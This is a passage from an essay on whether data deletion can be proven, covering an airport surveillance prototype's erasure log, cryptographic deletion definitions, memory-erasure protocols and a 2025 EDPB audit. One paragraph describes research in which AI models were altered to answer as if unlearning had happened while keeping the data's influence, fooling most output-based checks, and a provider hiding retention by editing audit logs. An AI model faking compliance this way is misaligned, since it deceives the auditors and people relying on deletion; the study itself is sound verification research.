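| The erasure ran | A record of which files the module processed, when and how, which nobody could edit afterwards | Direct support, if the log generator worked |
| Nobody can recover the listed files | An attempt to recover them, using the tools that a likely intruder would have | Weak support, from the module's check of its own work |
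| No other copy or derived data exist | A map of everywhere the footage and metadata went, and a search of each place | None |

Suppose that a passenger sets off a false alert and an operator traces him across four cameras before rejecting the clip. A day later, the log lists all the files in which he appeared. This is good evidence that the module processed them, but weaker evidence that they are unreadable, because a flash drive may hold old versions that the module cannot access. It is no evidence of what happened to a clip that someone had already exported for the police, the measurements of the man's height and pace, or a back-up. Neyland raises back-ups only in a note, where he asks whether expunging data should include them and to whom it would matter. It would matter to the passenger, since a back-up can hold the same picture as the original.

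Tests with marked frames can put an upper limit on how often erasure is likely to fail. If 0.01% of frames survived, independently of each other, a test with 30,000 marked frames would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95). At 15 frames a second, 30,000 frames is about 33 minutes of video from one camera. But if only 0.001% survived, the same test would have a 26% chance of finding one, and the hypothetical nine-camera airport would still accumulate about 113 orphans a day. Orphans may cluster, for instance where one deletion session ends and the next begins, so the tester would have to spread the marked frames across many sessions. A clean result would then be good evidence that the failure rate is low, but it could not show that the rate is zero.

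### Can anyone prove deletion?

Neyland concludes only that accountable deletion needs careful thought about what would make it accountable. The airport test revealed faults in one prototype. It could not support the stronger conclusion that deletion is unprovable, because another method, such as destroying encryption keys, might have worked.

A more general argument comes from cryptography. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out that an organisation cannot in general prove to a user that it has deleted the user's data, because a dishonest organisation could have made a secret copy. This would be true even if the secure erase module had worked perfectly.

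Another objection is that a log that exposes failure shows accountability working. This seems largely right. The project's staff knew about the orphan frames partly because of the log, and a regulator would learn more from a log that listed ten surviving files than from one that always reported success. Neyland calls the log disruptive, which reflects the position of people who had hoped to sell the machine. But exposing failure only helps if the record reaches someone with the power and motive to act on it, and the coordinators did not tell investors about it.

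Engineers can also object that proofs of erasure already exist. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a method for cheap devices with little memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), who tested seven protocols of this kind in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe how it works:

1. A more powerful computer, the verifier, sends the device a fresh random string as large as the device's memory.
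2. The device stores the string, which leaves no room for its old data.
3. The device computes a short code from the whole string, using the last bits it received as the key, and sends the code back.
4. The verifier computes the same code and compares the two.

The key comes last so that the device cannot process the string piece by piece and throw each piece away. Because a random string cannot be compressed, a device that secretly kept 20 bits of old data would have to drop 20 bits of the string and guess them later, with roughly a one in a million chance of success (1 in 2^20). Gil-Pons and colleagues caution that the original security proof is informal and does not specify what conditions the code function must satisfy.

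The method assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that the device gets no outside help. With help, the device could pass the string to another computer, keep its old data, and return the right answer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ban on outside help with the weaker assumption that communication with the helper is relatively slow. Its protocols time the device's replies. In an example that Gil-Pons and colleagues give, 71 timed exchanges with a device that has 8 kilobytes of memory guarantee that 90% of it is erased, with at most a one in a thousand chance that a cheating device passes.

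The devices in the 2025 tests had between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory, and the slower ones could take several seconds. A surveillance drive is far larger, but size alone would not rule the method out, since sending a terabyte at one gigabit per second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The method's assumptions are a bigger problem. The flash drive in Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, with 900 of its 1,024 gigabytes open to the user, could store a 900-gigabyte string and still have up to 124 gigabytes of old video on its chips. A surveillance server is also not isolated, because it has a network connection and other drives. Gil-Pons and colleagues add that research on these protocols aims to clear malware from devices and does not try to defeat advanced forensic recovery. At best, such a proof would show that one drive's accessible memory no longer held the footage, but not whether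 copies existed elsewhere.

### A definition that leaves no trace

Garg and colleagues set aside dishonest organisations and ask how an honest one can know whether it has deleted data properly. They compare two situations. In the "real" one, a person gives an organisation data and later has them deleted. In the "ideal" one, the person never gives it anything. The organisation complies if, after the deletion, its memory and everything the rest of the world has seen are almost the same in both:

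|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here D is any test meant to distinguish the two situations using the memory and the outsiders' view, and ε is negligibly small. For perfect compliance, ε is zero.

This is much stricter than removing a file. If the file leaves a gap between its neighbours, D can detect that something was there. One remedy is a history-independent data structure, whose layout depends only on its current contents. The organisation must also delete whatever it derived from the data, and it cannot pass the data to anyone else. Garg and colleagues offer a looser version for cases where the recipient also deletes reliably.

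Airport passengers do not hand over data or ask for deletion, but the same test is useful if the two situations differ only in whether a particular passenger walked through the terminal. A log entry for an hour of video from one camera would exist in both, but an entry for a clip of an abandoned suitcase would exist only if somebody had set off the alert. The airport log also recorded how long each file took to delete, which could differ slightly because compressed video of a busy hall usually takes up more space than video of an empty one. Adding a digital fingerprint of each file would help an auditor recognise a surviving copy, but it would also depend on who had walked past.

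This is a more exact version of the conceptual problem Neyland describes. The more a log helps an auditor identify what the system erased, the more likely it is to preserve a trace of the erased data. Garg and colleagues suggest a variant of their definition that would let an organisation record that it had deleted something, but not what. An airport could probably meet that standard with a log that listed only cameras and hours, though an auditor would learn less from it.

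Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the strict definition mixes up deletion and privacy by requiring that no outsider can tell the data were ever there. They propose a separate definition of deletion, which history-independent data structures satisfy, but say that many challenges remain before anyone can offer a universal definition. So it is not surprising that the airport project's members disagreed about what should count as deletion.

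A similar problem has arisen with machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from an AI model. The comparison is not Neyland's. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, considers a provider that keeps the data's influence and alters its audit logs to hide this. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested checks that rely on a model's answers. They used image-recognition models and three datasets, including one of faces, with requests to remove either a whole category or person, or 10% of the training examples. They then made the models answer as if unlearning had happened while leaving the internal processing intact, and the checks accepted these fakes about 97% of the time. Their alternative compares the internal processing of the original and the supposedly unlearned model.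 Its average accuracy was at least 94.9%, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But the verifier needs access to both models and has to trust the software that reads out their internal states.

### A design, a mechanism and evidence

A supplier that advertises privacy by design may have a design document that describes deletion, a mechanism that deletes reliably, or evidence that outsiders can check. The airport project had a detailed design, but its mechanism partly failed its live test, and the evidence stayed mostly with the project's own staff and ethics board. A supplier could also have an excellent mechanism but refuse to let anyone test it, so its customers would have to take its word.

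A leaflet promising secure deletion is evidence only of the system's design. A controller that has to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR would need at least the results of a deletion test, the model of drive and method of erasure used, and a list of every place the footage and metadata go. Ideally, it would also have permission to repeat the test with its own marked footage. None of this rules out a secret copy. The public has to rely on the controller to guard against one through access controls, contracts and inspections.

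Neyland also questions the assumption behind many privacy technologies that people's privacy is not at risk once their data no longer exist. This is roughly true of future uses of the data, provided that every copy is gone. But the assumption leaves out what an operator saw before the deletion and how it feels to be under constant surveillance. He also notes that the drafters of the new data protection law assumed it would counter intrusive algorithms on citizens' behalf. He was unsure how far the public had asked for this or would think it enough.

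### What regulators found in 2025

In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, launched a coordinated check of how controllers implement the right to erasure, and it reported the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Thirty-two data protection authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, of which 764 answered. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while the others began by gathering facts. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

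That rating may be generous, because it rests largely on controllers' own answers to a questionnaire, though some authorities also examined internal documents. The worst-prepared organisations may also be missing, since the possible reasons for low response in some countries included having no procedure for erasure requests and fear of an investigation. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years, so the exercise is weaker evidence about systems like the airport's, which are supposed to delete footage every day without a request.

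Many of the problems concerned data that controllers had failed to find or had not deleted, which an accurate deletion log could still omit. Seventeen authorities reported missing, incomplete or outdated procedures, and a few noted that controllers had trouble identifying all the data a request covered. Half the authorities raised concerns about back-ups. Many controllers excluded these by default, and some waited for a new back-up to overwrite the old one. Other controllers only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

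The EDPB nevertheless lists software that automatically generates records "as proof of deletion" among its best practices. TechFirm tried to build something close to this, but "proof" is too strong a word for such records. Elsewhere the EDPB gives better advice, telling controllers to verify that data has been erased and to be able to demonstrate it. It recommends following established standards but does not give a test.

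The EDPB's advice on back-ups also involves remembering what to forget. It accepts that changing a back-up is not always wise, because an organisation may need it intact after an attack. In that case, the organisation should keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the old data. The strict definition of Garg and colleagues would forbid this record of who asked for deletion, but it is still worth keeping, since restoring a back-up without it could undo the deletions.

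Regulators can punish a failure to delete data without deciding what would prove that deletion succeeded, because one surviving record is enough to show that an organisation kept something it should have erased. Before the 2025 exercise, Finland's authority fined a private parking enforcement company €75,000, partly for keeping personal data it no longer needed. A court later reduced the fine to €70,000 but upheld the authority's orders and reprimands.
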